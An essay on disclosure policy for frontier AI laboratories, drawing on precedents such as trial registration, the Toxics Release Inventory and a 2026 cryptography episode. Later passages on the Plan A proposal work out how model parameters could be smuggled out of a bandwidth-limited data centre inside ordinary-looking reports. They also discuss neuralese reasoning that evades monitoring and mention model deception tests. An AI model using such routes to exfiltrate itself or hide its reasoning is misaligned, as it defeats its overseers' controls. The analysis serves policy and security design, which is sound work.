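In the early 1970s, biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms and grow the result in bacteria, a technique called recombinant DNA. Some feared they might accidentally create a dangerous microbe. In 1974, leading researchers agreed to pause some of these experiments and asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds much of American medical research, to draw up guidelines. Scientists from many countries met at Asilomar, California, in February 1975 to discuss the hazards, and the NIH released its guidelines on 23 June 1976.

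Many of the scientists had expected to regulate themselves. But Harvard University was planning a special laboratory for the work in Cambridge, and a local weekly newspaper ran an exposé. According to Science for the People's *Current Opinion*, the city council held two hearings before overflow audiences, then voted 5–4 for a three-month moratorium on the more dangerous experiments. The moratorium covered those that needed P3 or P4 laboratories, the two strictest of four containment levels. The council also set up a review board.

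In a letter to the city council (City of Cambridge, 1976), the city manager, James Sullivan, explained how he had chosen the board. He rejected a mixture of supporters, opponents and neutral citizens because the two camps would spend their time trying to win over the neutrals. He rejected a panel of scientists because the disagreement was among scientists, and he doubted that he could find many who knew the subject and had an open mind. He chose residents instead, among them a structural engineer, a former mayor, a public health nurse and the secretary of a hospital's board. The city's health commissioner chaired the board, and another member specialized in infectious diseases.

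Sullivan asked the board whether P3 research in Cambridge "may have any adverse effect on public health within the City". This was much narrower than asking whether gene splicing was wise. He gave the members the NIH guidelines and material from both sides. They could hire scientific consultants with his approval, request laboratory plans, and ask for reports from the safety committees at Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Residents could send questions to the board.

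In January 1977, the board recommended allowing the research in P3 laboratories, under the NIH guidelines and some extra restrictions. The Harvard Crimson reported that George Wald and Matthew Meselson, two scientists who disagreed about the research, both admired the board's work. Wald said it had done "a very important and highly successful job educating itself".

The council adopted all eight of the board's proposals in February. *City Council Approves DNA Research* (Dalton) describes how the mayor, Alfred Vellucci, tried to ban the research completely, lost, and then voted for the rules with everyone else. The rules created a five-member committee to oversee all such research in the city. According to the National Library of Medicine, they also went beyond the national guidelines by giving laboratory technicians seats on the universities' safety committees and requiring safety training.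 *DNA Panel Hears Advice, Ponders Goals* (Dahl, 1977) reports that in December three members of the original board were advising the new committee on how to do its job.

The citizens therefore changed how the laboratories worked, about seven months after the moratorium. Nobody knows whether their extra rules prevented an accident. The case is good evidence that ordinary people can judge a technical dispute if they have time, documents and access to experts. It is weaker evidence that publicity alone changes conduct, because the universities knew that the council could forbid the research.

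### Trials that announce their aims in advance

A medical trial usually measures several things, such as deaths, heart attacks and blood pressure. If researchers can choose the main one after seeing the results, they can make a useless drug look good. Suppose a useless drug has a 1 in 40 chance of appearing to help on any one measure, and the measures are independent. With ten measures, the chance that the drug appears to help on at least one is 1 − (39/40)^10, or about 22%.

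Registration removes this freedom, because researchers must publicly declare their main measure before they have the results. A 1997 US law created a public register, ClinicalTrials.gov, and a few years later many major journals began refusing to publish trials not registered in advance.

*Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) compared 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements for heart disease, all funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. None of the 30 trials published before 2000 had been registered in advance, and 17 of them (57%) found a significant benefit on the main measure. All 25 trials published later had been registered in advance, and only two of them (8%) found a significant benefit.

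Twelve of the 25 later trials found a significant benefit on another heart-related measure. Without registration, researchers could have presented that measure as the main one, and the later trials might have looked about as successful as the earlier ones.

Kaplan and Irvin considered several other explanations. The later drugs did not face stiffer competition, since the proportion of trials that used a placebo hardly changed (60% before and 64% after). Drug companies had supported 23 of the later trials, which should have made favourable results more common. Ordinary heart care may have improved, leaving less for a new treatment to add, and this is harder to rule out. The institute had also become directly involved in nearly 80% of the later trials, whereas outside researchers had initiated most of the earlier ones. Kaplan and Irvin accept that their study cannot establish the cause, since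 anything else that changed around 2000 could have produced the same pattern. The twelve trials suggest that registration was probably part of the explanation, but nobody can tell from this sample how large a part.

Announcing a trial doesn't guarantee that its results will be made public. In 2007, the register added a results database. *Update on the clinical trial landscape* reports that researchers posted results for only 36% of completed trials from that year, though this was higher than the 8.7% to 24.5% posted for earlier years.

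### The Toxics Release Inventory

In 1984, a chemical accident in Bhopal, India, killed more than 2,000 people. Two years later, the US Congress required factories to report each year how many pounds of each listed chemical they released into the air, water and land. The Environmental Protection Agency publishes the figures in the Toxics Release Inventory, which covered 581 chemicals by 2007, according to the Government Accountability Office's *Toxic Chemical Releases* (2007).

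The inventory set no limits on releases, yet reported releases fell by more than 45% between 1988 and 1994. Bui (2005) notes in *Public Disclosure of Private Information as a Tool for Regulating Environmental Emissions* that many people judged the inventory a striking success. Researchers have since disputed how much of the fall was real and how much of it disclosure caused.

Factories report their own releases, and the government checks only a small sample. *The Political Economy of Transparency* (Fung, Weil and colleagues, 2004) found that some companies had made "paper" reductions by changing their definitions or estimation methods. Others may have switched to unlisted but more toxic chemicals. *Assessing the Accuracy of Self-Reported Data* (Marchi and Hamilton, 2006) compared reported reductions with readings from the EPA's air monitors, which did not always show similar falls. The reports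 can also exaggerate pollution. A ProPublica reporter investigated an apparent hot spot of cancer-causing air in Portland and found that it wasn't real.

Still, the figures do track actual pollution. *Fetal Exposures to Toxic Releases and Infant Health* (Currie and Schmieder, 2008) linked higher reported releases to shorter pregnancies and lower birth weights, which would be surprising if the companies had invented the numbers.

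Disclosure's contribution is harder to establish because nobody had tracked toxic releases before it began. Bui studied oil refineries, which cannot easily swap one raw material for another. The refineries had become substantially cleaner, but much of the improvement was a by-product of older rules on ordinary air pollutants, such as sulphur and nitrogen oxides. Equipment that removed these pollutants apparently removed some of the toxic chemicals too.

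Earlier researchers had argued that disclosure worked through the stock market, since the share prices of polluting companies fell when their pollution figures came out. Bui pointed out that all the companies' figures came out on the same day, so their share prices were not independent evidence. After correcting for this, Bui found almost no significant effect for oil companies.

Konar and Cohen (1997), as summarised by Fung and colleagues, studied the 40 companies whose shares reacted most to the disclosure of their toxic releases. These companies cut their releases by an average of 1.84 pounds per thousand dollars of revenue, compared with 0.17 pounds for other companies in their industries. Bad publicity probably influenced some of them, though heavy polluters also had more to cut.

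Bui concluded that disclosure most likely worked through state and local governments, which used the data to write stricter rules. Later falls in pollution are just as hard to attribute to disclosure. Reported air releases fell 57% between 2007 and 2017, according to ENR's *EPA Data Says Industrial Toxin Release is Down*, but electricity companies accounted for the largest share, and many of them were replacing coal with cheaper gas anyway.

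### When disclosure works

Fung and colleagues compared eight American disclosure schemes and concluded that a scheme succeeds only if people notice the information, understand it and change what they do. The organisation that disclosed it must then notice the change and respond in a way that serves the public. They rated the Toxics Release Inventory only moderately effective, because few home buyers or job seekers looked at it.

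Restaurant hygiene grades in Los Angeles County come close to ideal disclosure. Since 1997, restaurants have had to display a grade from A to C in the window. Diners see the grade as they are deciding where to eat, understand it at once and can easily go elsewhere. Owners soon notice the effect on revenue, which rose 5.7% at restaurants with an A and fell 1% at those with a C. Average hygiene scores improved by 5.3%, and fewer people went to hospital with food-related illnesses.

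Report cards on hospitals in New York and Pennsylvania did much less good. Few patients knew about them, and patients who arrive by ambulance or whose insurance covers only certain hospitals have little choice of where to go.

*Full Disclosure* (Fung, Graham and Weil, 2007) lists six features of problems that disclosure can help to solve. The table applies them to frontier AI.

| What disclosure needs | An example from another field | Does frontier AI have it? |
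|---|---|---|
| Missing information that somebody can supply | Knowing the date of an earthquake would save lives, but nobody can predict it | Partly: laboratories know a lot that outsiders don't, but they can't foresee everything a model will do |
| Agreement on how to measure improvement | Parents and teachers disagree about what test scores show about a school | Rarely: tests go out of date, and experts dispute the results |
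| Information that users can follow | Workers in one study understood about two-thirds of their chemical safety sheets | Mostly through journalists, researchers and other go-betweens |
| Users who can change their choices | Many patients have little choice of hospital | Customers can switch products; bystanders have no such choice |
| Disclosers who can improve | Carmakers can prevent rollovers only if safer designs are feasible | Yes for isolation and monitoring; less clearly for a model's hidden aims |
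| Tolerance of uneven results | Congress banned leaded petrol instead of labelling it, because lead can damage children's brains | Not for dangers that one careless laboratory could impose on everyone |

The last row shows a limit to what disclosure can achieve. If a single failure could be catastrophic, it would not be enough for most laboratories to respond well to public pressure. Fung and colleagues see disclosure as a complement to other rules, and would use direct limits for dangers of this kind.

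### Industries that hid what they knew

Bommasani and colleagues, whose report influenced California's AI law, looked for lessons in industries that had concealed dangers. Tobacco companies confirmed in their own research that smoking was harmful, while paying for campaigns that made the question look open. The government first required a warning on cigarette packets in 1966, after the companies had lobbied to keep it to a single line. A 1998 settlement required them to pay an estimated $200 billion to $240 billion over the next 25 years.

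Oil companies also had early warnings. A 1968 report commissioned by the American Petroleum Institute linked rising carbon dioxide to melting ice caps and rising seas. In 1980, the institute published a booklet that played down the danger, six months after an expert had told its task force that climate change could "bring world economic growth to a halt".

Bommasani and colleagues stress that AI companies may have different motives, and that many have called for transparency. They also conclude that transparency is not enough without independent checks. The tobacco case supports this conclusion, because doctors published strong evidence against smoking in the 1950s and the companies still confused the public. An admission from the companies would have been much harder to dispute, which is a good reason to require disclosure of internal research.

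The energy case is less convincing. Bommasani and colleagues think that outside assessment of the oil companies' research could have led to better policy. Fung and colleagues consider global warming a poor subject for disclosure because it comes mainly from overuse of a shared resource and only secondarily from a lack of information. Legislators might have acted sooner if they had seen the companies' forecasts, but each country would still have had a reason to wait for others to cut emissions first. AI laboratories are in a similar position if each understands a danger but carries on because its competitors do.

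### Tests that change every year

Benzene releases were measured in pounds from 1988 to 1994, so anyone could follow the trend. Few AI tests stay useful for that long, because models begin to score near the maximum. Even the researchers who score AI companies on openness have had to change their questions.

Measures of a laboratory's conduct should stay useful longer than measures of its models' abilities. Outsiders could track how many days a laboratory takes to disclose an incident, or what proportion of its test transcripts anyone has checked. But a lasting measure can still encourage the wrong behavior. Journalists treated pounds of pollution as a measure of danger and listed the worst polluters, which encouraged managers to cut total weight regardless of how harmful the chemicals were. Similarly, a laboratory judged by its number of incidents could improve its record by looking less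 hard for them.

Laboratories could make tests that change over time more useful by borrowing from trial registration. Before running a test, a laboratory could publish which result would make it delay or restrict a model. Safety frameworks usually leave the company some freedom to decide which scores count as evidence of a dangerous ability. Anthropic's objections to its own manipulation test, for example, would be more persuasive if it had published them before seeing the score.

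### People who cannot leave

A diner can avoid a restaurant with a C in the window, but someone who cancels a ChatGPT subscription is still exposed to any agent that escapes from one of OpenAI's tests. Bommasani and colleagues write that individuals cannot meaningfully "opt out" of AI's effects on society. Customers also can't boycott an internal model, because the company doesn't sell it.

Mortgage lending offers a better model for AI than restaurants do. Since 1975, American banks have had to publish figures on their lending, which now cover borrowers' race, sex and income. These figures were little help to a family that a bank had turned down, but community groups could do more with them because regulators considered a bank's lending record when it asked to merge with another bank. Fung and colleagues rate this scheme highly effective. Minority borrowers' share of home loans rose from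 17% in 1993 to 25% in 2000, though low interest rates and government-backed loans also helped.

Disclosure about AI is therefore most likely to work if it reaches someone whose decisions matter to the laboratory, such as a regulator or a large customer. Getting the laboratory's own attention should be easy. Some chemical manufacturers promised drastic cuts in pollution almost a year before the public saw their first figures, and a laboratory that has to publish a report may well fix problems beforehand.

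### Experiments out of sight

Cambridge's citizens learned about the gene-splicing research partly because Harvard needed a special laboratory for it. But an AI company can start a dangerous experiment in a data centre without changing how the building looks from the street. Even in 1977, Barbara Ackerman, a member of the Cambridge council, argued that a ban would only drive scientists to work "in their basements in Belmont", a neighbouring town.

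Medical researchers had to register their trials to publish them in a major journal. AI companies don't need a journal's approval, and many of their experiments are for internal use. Marchi and Hamilton could check factories' reports against air monitors, but no such monitor exists for the work a model does inside a laboratory. Unless the model leaves traces elsewhere, as at Hugging Face, outsiders depend on inspectors, whistleblowers and the company's fear of punishment for a false report. Fung and colleagues recommend substantial penalties and rigorous enforcement for any disclosure scheme, and criticise the Toxics Release Inventory for lacking systematic audits.

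Disclosure rules also need people to defend them after the scandal that produced them fades. In 2007, the GAO warned that EPA actions could reduce the information about toxic releases available to many communities. In May 2026, the US Securities and Exchange Commission proposed letting companies report to investors twice a year instead of four times, according to the University of Oxford Faculty of Law blogs (2026). It also proposed rescinding climate disclosure rules it had adopted two years earlier.

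Fung and colleagues found that disclosure schemes were more likely to weaken than to improve. The ones that grew stronger had the support of organised groups of users and benefited at least some of the companies that had to disclose. Food companies, for instance, supported nutrition labels partly because the labels helped them charge more for healthier products. Similarly, an AI laboratory that already publishes a lot might support strict disclosure rules because they would force its more secretive competitors to publish as much.

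## When can openness about AI research do harm?

An accurate report about an AI model might endanger people. *Information Hazards* (2011), by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, examines the risks of spreading true information that may cause harm or help someone cause it. Some of these risks come from specific data, such as the genetic sequence of a deadly virus. Others come from a general idea, even without the details, or from drawing attention to something already public that an attacker might have overlooked.

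### Three things a laboratory might publish

Suppose that Heron, the imaginary model, can break into the patient-record software used by a thousand hospitals. Its laboratory could publish that Heron can do this, how Heron does it, or how the laboratory built Heron.

Disclosing only that the hospitals' software has a flaw would warn the hospitals, but criminals would also learn that there is a flaw worth looking for. Finding it might take them months without a model like Heron. With a description of the attack, they could break in the same day, though this danger shrinks as the hospitals repair their software. The training methods would be little use to a criminal without a data centre, but a rival company or a hostile government could use them to build its own Heron, with all of its other abilities and none of its safeguards. Repairing the hospitals' software would not remove that danger.

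The public mostly needs to know what a model can do, while most of the danger lies in the details of attacks and training. Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, similarly separates access to a model from material for analysing its risks and material for copying it. She warns that these categories overlap. Training data, for example, can help researchers look for biases but also help competitors copy the model. Even the bare fact that a model has a capability can hint at how it works. If a laboratory announced that Heron had broken a code through mathematics rather than a programming error, specialists would know where to start looking.

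### Helping attackers

In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could continue a piece of text for several paragraphs. The company feared that people would use it to write fake news, impersonate others online, and mass-produce spam and abuse. It published a paper and the smallest version of the model, but at first withheld the larger versions, the training data and the training code. Over nine months it released the model in four sizes, while its own staff and outside partners studied the possible harms. Solaiman, who worked on the release at OpenAI, calls this a staged release.

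When OpenAI released the full GPT-2 model in November 2019, it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. In a survey by researchers at Cornell University, people rated the full model's text 6.91 out of 10 for credibility, and the next-largest model's 6.72. Other partners found that extremists could adapt the model to write propaganda. OpenAI had therefore been right that GPT-2 could produce convincing falsehoods, but few people seem to have used it that way in 2019. Nobody can tell whether the delay helped, because nobody knows what would have happened without it.

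The delay was also shorter than OpenAI intended, lasting about six months. OpenAI had withheld the full-sized model, but its paper gave others enough information to copy it, explaining how GPT-2 worked and how the company had collected the training text by following links that Reddit users had upvoted. *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, Shevlane's study based on 42 interviews with AI researchers, examines how far staged release depended on coordination with other researchers. One undergraduate announced his own copy and then decided not to release it. But in August, two master's students at Brown University published a copy of the full-sized model, which they estimated would cost about $50,000 in computing to reproduce.

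Delay works better when defenders have something to finish in the meantime. If the hospitals need eight weeks to repair their software, the laboratory can publish the details of Heron's attack after eight weeks. GPT-2 had no equivalent date, because nobody could fix the public's willingness to believe fake news. Delay also fails if the withheld material leaks. In 2022, Stability AI let people use its image model, Stable Diffusion, on its servers before releasing the parameters. According to Solaiman, the parameters leaked 12 days later.

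### The weaknesses in encryption

Banks, hospitals and messaging apps rely on encryption, which scrambles data so that only someone with the right key can read it. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* described two attacks that its researchers had found using Claude Mythos Preview. One significantly weakened HAWK, a new scheme for digital signatures. The other worked on a version of AES, a widely used cipher, that scrambles the data fewer times than the full cipher does. Neither attack affected a system in use, so the company could publish the details without putting anyone's data at risk.

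Other discoveries stayed secret for longer. In a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) reported that researchers at the two companies, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies had promptly told the US government and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when.

The *New York Times* reported that the National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes for the US government, had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research (summarised in Faisal, 2026, *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*). The agency reportedly wanted the companies to confine any further work to a small team that would coordinate with it. As of 4 December, neither the agency nor the companies had publicly confirmed or denied this.

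VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, reports that Google had also made progress, though less, and that it was unclear whether all the companies had paused. He adds that the companies had not cracked encryption but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power. That sounds more alarming than the joint statement, but both accounts could be true if assembling the computing power would take a long time.

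| Subject | What the public learned by 6 December | What stayed secret |
|---|---|---|
| The weaknesses | They are in the mathematics behind some encryption now in use | Which kinds of encryption |
| The danger | The companies see no immediate threat to the public | Whether the attacks could break the encryption or only weaken it |
| The discovery | Two companies made it separately with unreleased models, in "recent months" | The methods and the exact dates |
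| The remedy | Organisations should move to post-quantum encryption, which does not share these weaknesses | Nothing that an ordinary organisation needs |
| The reported pause | Journalists' accounts from unnamed sources | Who agreed to it, and on what terms |

Post-quantum encryption is designed to resist quantum computers, which could one day solve the mathematical problems that protect much of today's data. It was already available when the companies made their discoveries, so a bank could replace its old encryption without knowing what was wrong with it. On 2 December, the NSA and two other federal offices said that the advances did not present "an immediate and widespread threat" to the affected cryptography, but urged a faster upgrade. The companies promised to move their own systems in the first half of 2027, instead of several years later.

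The secrecy probably did harm. An eavesdropper can record encrypted messages today and read them years later, after somebody breaks the code, so every month that an organisation keeps its old encryption adds to what the eavesdropper may eventually read. According to VandeHei, the secrecy lasted for months. Organisations had some notice, because President Trump had signed an order in June to speed up the move to new encryption, but they didn't know about the new reason to hurry.

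The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser supports careful disclosure but not a slowdown in research (*In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, 2026). She argues that people need time to assess and repair a weakness before the details come out. She doesn't want the research itself slowed, because people come to trust a code when attempts to break it fail, and because nobody can assume that a mathematical discovery will stay inside one country or a few laboratories. The article discloses that she co-founded a company that sells encryption products, but her argument doesn't depend on that.

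Her distinction is harder to maintain if laboratories cannot keep secrets. VandeHei reports that some intelligence officials feared China might steal this work, a risk that would not exist if nobody made the discovery. But a weakness in the mathematics exists whether or not American companies look for it, and if they paused permanently, somebody else would find it first. Limiting the work to a small team is a reasonable compromise, since the research can continue while fewer people know the results.

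The NSA protects American communications but also spies on foreign ones, so it may have a reason to keep a weakness secret longer than defenders would like. Cryptographers outside the government could help judge how long secrecy is justified. The Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG) consists of 21 cryptographers, some of them working in Singapore, Germany and France, who advise on how to disclose a broken code and inform the people affected. Such a group could examine the evidence in confidence and warn the public if officials were waiting too long.

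### Leaks and races

Training methods are the hardest to share safely, because a rival that learns them can use them for any purpose. A laboratory can usually summarise a model's abilities and incidents without describing its methods, just as a carmaker can publish crash results without publishing its engine design. Anthropic gave the danger of rivals learning training methods as its reason for redacting much of METR's November assessment. The joint statement also left out the exact dates of the cryptographic discoveries, presumably because a rival could use them to work out how much effort such a discovery takes.

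Bostrom's *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017) treats openness about source code, scientific results, data, safety techniques, capabilities and goals as separate questions. Bostrom expected more openness to be mostly beneficial in the short term, because more people could use and improve the technology. He was less sure about the period when developers came close to building very advanced AI. If they had shared their code and science, the leader would be only slightly ahead and could not spend much time on safety without being overtaken. For example, if a safety measure took six months to apply and the nearest rival was two months behind, a leader that applied it would lose the race.

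Bostrom thought openness about safety techniques and goals was probably good, even in the long term. Openness also lets outsiders help make AI safe and may prevent one group from gaining too much power. He was more doubtful about disclosing what AI systems can do, which is the kind of openness that public scrutiny mainly requires.

A simple model of a race shows why. In *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman imagined teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a level of skill and chooses a level of care, which is also the probability that its AI will be safe. Care slows a team down, so the winner is the team with the highest score, where

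score = skill − care

In one example, two teams each have a skill level equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and each considers a rival's victory as bad as a disaster. If neither team knows its own skill or its rival's, each does best by choosing a care level of 1/2, which leaves a 50% chance of disaster. If both skill levels are public, the leader can take only as much care as the size of its lead without letting a careless rival overtake it. The average lead is 1/3, so the chance of disaster rises to about 67%.

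In this model, disclosure can also reduce the danger when one team is far ahead. A team that knows it is 0.8 ahead will choose a care level of 0.8, which is much safer than 1/2. News of progress is therefore most dangerous when the competitors are close together.

But the model includes only the competitors. Legislators who learn how close the race is might impose a safety rule on every laboratory, so that none would lose its place by taking care. Laboratories also learn about one another from products and from employees who change jobs, so competitors may learn less from a public report than everyone else does. Secrecy can speed up a race too. In the late 1950s, many Americans wrongly believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in missiles, which added to the pressure to build more. Regular reports on what AI systems can do might prevent that kind of mistake, but reports that describe the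 methods behind those abilities would narrow the gap between competitors.

### A reason not to look

A laboratory that must report every danger it finds can avoid reporting dangers by not testing for them. Suppose Heron's laboratory is considering a test with a 30% chance of revealing a serious danger. Reporting the danger would delay the product and cost the laboratory $100 million, while finding it early would save $20 million in repairs and lawsuits. Even if the test itself were free, running it would therefore cost the laboratory 0.3 × ($100 million − $20 million), or $24 million, on average. A manager who cared only about money would skip the test, although the danger might cause the public far more than $100 million of harm.

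A duty to test addresses this if the penalty is large enough. If the authorities caught half of the laboratories that skipped the test, the fine would have to exceed $48 million to change the manager's mind. California's maximum fine of $1 million would make almost no difference.

A laboratory could still comply with a testing requirement by running an easy test and finding nothing. Regulators could prevent this by specifying the test or letting an outside evaluator choose it. They could also encourage honesty by treating a laboratory that reports a danger more leniently than one that hides it. The problem is smaller for abilities that customers will pay for, because a laboratory wants to measure those anyway. It is greatest for tests that can produce only bad news, such as tests of whether a model deceives its developer.

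If the reports about it are accurate, the cryptography case may discourage testing. Two companies looked for weaknesses, promptly told the government, and were then asked to stop looking. Another laboratory might conclude that it would be better off not testing its models' code-breaking. Letting a small team continue the research would make that conclusion less tempting, provided that laboratories trust the government to keep its word.

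### False alarms and advertising

The public may also misunderstand what it hears. In late November, before the official warnings, a rumour spread that an AI laboratory had broken RSA-2048, a common form of encryption. Tangermann (2026), in *Rumors of an Apocalyptic Cryptography Vulnerability at a Top AI Lab*, reports that an Anthropic engineer had shared a link to a page on the CIRG's website for a "forthcoming statement". Elon Musk said he had heard the rumour too, and on 30 November Germany's cybersecurity agency said it was reviewing the claim.

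Some of the talk had an even weaker basis. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography* (2026), thinks much of it came from readers who mistook a guess by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson for a report. Aaronson had predicted that laboratories were almost certainly "sitting on one or more bombshells".

Anthropic then published real but unrelated research on lattices, the mathematics behind some post-quantum encryption. The US standards agency, NIST (2026), assessed these results and remained confident in its post-quantum standards. By then the government had issued its own warning about the secret discoveries, and people could confuse the two sets of findings. Geller (2026) reported in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* that experts saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption. The week's warnings also unsettled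 cryptocurrency markets, according to Faisal.

This episode could support either side. The government's warning confused people, but the most frightening rumour spread when officials and companies were saying almost nothing. CyberScoop's *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’* (2026) blames the lack of details for the increasingly dire speculation. An early summary of the danger and the remedy would probably have calmed people more than silence did.

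Such a summary could not have addressed every rumour. If the companies had denied breaking one kind of encryption after another, anyone could have identified the weak one from the missing denial. This gave the companies a good reason to refuse to discuss particular codes, but they could have explained it in November.

Warnings can also be good advertising. Critics accused OpenAI of seeking publicity when it withheld GPT-2, and the suspicion is stronger now that OpenAI and Anthropic both plan to go public. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) describes the companies trying to convince investors that their businesses are growing fast while assuring governments that their models do not pose unacceptable risks. Warning about a model while promising restraint can help them do both.

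A warning is more credible if the company gives something up by issuing it or if outsiders can check it. The joint statement meets the first condition fairly well, since the companies played down the danger and committed to replacing their own encryption years early. It meets the second less well because, although other cryptographers can test a published attack like the one on HAWK, nobody outside a small circle can examine the secret ones. Even the government made its assessment in consultation with the companies. A group like the CIRG could check the secret attacks in confidence.

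### Seeing without power

Disclosure can also do harm by making people think a problem has been dealt with when it has not. In *Seeing without Knowing* (2018), Mike Ananny and Kate Crawford criticise the assumption that people who can see inside a system can understand and govern it. If the people in charge have nothing to fear from exposure, they can carry on as before, and the public may become cynical. Disclosure can leave individuals to find and interpret the information themselves, and an organisation can hide an important fact among thousands of unimportant ones.

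A bank's customers now know that some encryption has weaknesses, but they can't replace the encryption their bank uses. A laboratory could mention an alarming test result on page 180 of a system card and later say, truthfully, that it had told everyone. Ananny and Crawford recommend examining the people and institutions that run a system as well as its software. Their argument is a better reason to give somebody the power to act on what a laboratory discloses than to have the laboratory disclose less, because people who don't know about a danger have even less power over it.

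The cryptography case also shows the reverse problem, in which officials use power that the public cannot see. According to VandeHei, the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knew, and the administration has rejected or pulled back several of them. He compares this to "a secret regulatory regime", though he approves of how the government handled the encryption problem. A model's test scores would not reveal who stopped it or why, but officials could publish how many models they have delayed, and under what legal authority, without helping anyone break a code.

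## How much of AI research should be opened, and to whom?

People who want to open up AI research disagree about how far to go. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, would make nearly all of it public at once. Patel and Brinton would let laboratories keep their research private but make them release each model before using it to build the next. Charnock and colleagues would give summaries to the public and details to regulators and evaluators.

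| | Total research transparency | Release before internal use | Tiered disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| What outsiders see | Code, experiments, training runs and models' written reasoning | The model, or a version of it with safeguards | How laboratories use and guard their internal models |
| Who sees it | Everyone, including competitors and foreign governments | Everyone who can use the product | The public sees summaries; regulators and evaluators see details |
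| How soon | Almost immediately | Before the model helps to build its successor | Every 90 days, or sooner after a big change |
| Main cost | Training methods leak | Strangers can misuse the model | The public has to trust the few who see the details |

### Opening nearly everything

Total research transparency is part of Plan A, which the AI Futures Project published in July 2026. Under the plan, the United States and China would regulate frontier AI jointly, so that neither had to cut corners for fear of the other racing ahead. Daniel Kokotajlo, whose team wrote it, offers it as a proposal, not a prediction, according to Rodriguez and Cox's summary of his interview on the 80,000 Hours podcast. He hopes to replace the present race with about a decade of slower, more open development.

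Cotra (2026) explains in *Total research transparency would be nice* that everyone could see almost everything an AI researcher can see and run almost any experiment a researcher can run. The main exceptions are a model's parameters and customers' data, which would stay private.

The plan separates two kinds of data centre so that research can be opened to the public without releasing model parameters. Inference data centres would run finished models for customers. Anyone could send a request, but only the verified output of an approved model could leave the centre. Research data centres would handle all training and experiments, and run any AI agents that help with them. Companies would still own these centres, but American and Chinese auditors would monitor them. Members of the public could buy computing time there and, for example, run their own tests on a half-trained model.

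Information from the research data centres would go into three databases:

- The opaque internal database would hold the parameters, some of the training data and some of the training settings. Nobody could look at it directly, including the company's own researchers.
- The transparent internal database would hold everything else, such as code and the models' written reasoning. Only people on the site could read it directly.
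- The transparent public database would record everything that went in or out. Anyone could request a document from the transparent internal database, or have an AI search it and write a report, and the result would appear here.

Only about 1 megabyte a second could leave the research data centres, and people would bid for shares of that capacity in a continuous auction. This would be plenty for readers, because at 2,000 characters a page it allows about 500 pages a second, or some 43 million a day.

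A limit of 1 megabyte a second on outgoing data would slow a thief but not prevent the theft. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte, or a million megabytes. Copying it out at that rate would take a million seconds, or about 11.6 days. That delay is too short to keep a valuable model safe, so the plan needs other protections.

Publicity is one obstacle to stealing a model's parameters through the connection to the public database. A thief would need the whole connection for 11.6 days, which would shut out every other user, and the database would keep a copy of everything sent. A more patient thief might hide the parameters inside ordinary-looking reports. At 1% of the connection's capacity, the theft would take more than three years, and the model would be obsolete by then. At 10%, it would take less than four months, so somebody would have to check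 the reports for hidden data.

The limit does not block other routes. Finished models have to travel to the inference data centres over a much faster link, and an employee might carry out a disk. Both kinds of data centre would therefore need guards, tightly controlled links and software that stops even the staff from copying the parameters, all good enough to defeat a hostile government.

### The price in leaked methods

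The AI Futures Project estimated how much of the progress in training methods would leak to secret projects under this regime and two stricter ones.

| Regime | What leaves the research site | Estimated share of methods leaked |
|---|---|---|
| Total research transparency | Nearly everything except parameters and some data and settings | 67% |
| Filtered transparency | Reports that both governments have approved, parameters bound for inference centres, and researchers going home | 47% |
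| Algorithmic security | Parameters bound for inference centres; researchers and auditors stay on the site | 14% |

The estimates are very rough, and the group admits it has no security expertise. The first figure is below 100% presumably because some improvements come from large datasets and settings that would stay hidden. The second is high because researchers remember what they learn at work. If these figures are about right, redacting the reports would prevent only 20 percentage points of leakage. Preventing most of it would mean confining researchers to the site and cutting off their outside contact, and the public would learn nothing it could use to judge whether the research was safe.

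The group accepts the leakage because it thinks poor regulation is more dangerous than secret projects. If the research stayed closed, officials deciding which training techniques to ban would have to rely on experts at the companies they were regulating, since nobody else would have the latest facts. With open research, academics and competitors could point out mistakes. The group also thinks it is extremely hard to keep methods from a determined government, so it would rather limit the discovery of new ones and have most progress come from adding computing power. A secret project could then copy the published methods but would still need a great many chips.

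Openness might also remove some bad incentives. A model that reasoned in neuralese, meaning numbers no human could read, might be more capable but would be harder to monitor. At present, each company has a reason to work on neuralese in case a competitor develops it first. If everyone could see everyone else's research, a company would gain no lasting advantage from neuralese and could check that its competitors weren't working on it.

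Openness can discourage even research that everybody wants, because a company has less reason to pay for an expensive safety technique if its competitors can copy it as soon as it works. The AI Futures Project also concedes that companies might avoid studying their models' misbehaviour if they could not hide the embarrassing results.

A more basic difficulty is that the scheme depends on the treaty. Sharing methods shrinks the leader's advantage, which matters less under Plan A because the two governments would limit the pace. A laboratory that published its methods today would lose some of its lead with no such limit in place.

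### What an evaluator would gain

Cotra wrote her assessment of the idea shortly after helping to run METR's investigation of four AI companies. METR had to explain in advance why each piece of information it wanted to publish was closely connected to the risk of misaligned models, so it needed an outline of its argument before it had the evidence. It could ask whether a company's models reasoned in neuralese, and all four companies said theirs did not. It could not make open-ended requests, such as asking for a detailed description of the training process, which might have revealed a danger nobody had thought of.

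Lawyers and communications staff reviewed the companies' answers. For months, only a few people at METR could see and discuss all the material, and many new considerations came up when they could talk to others.

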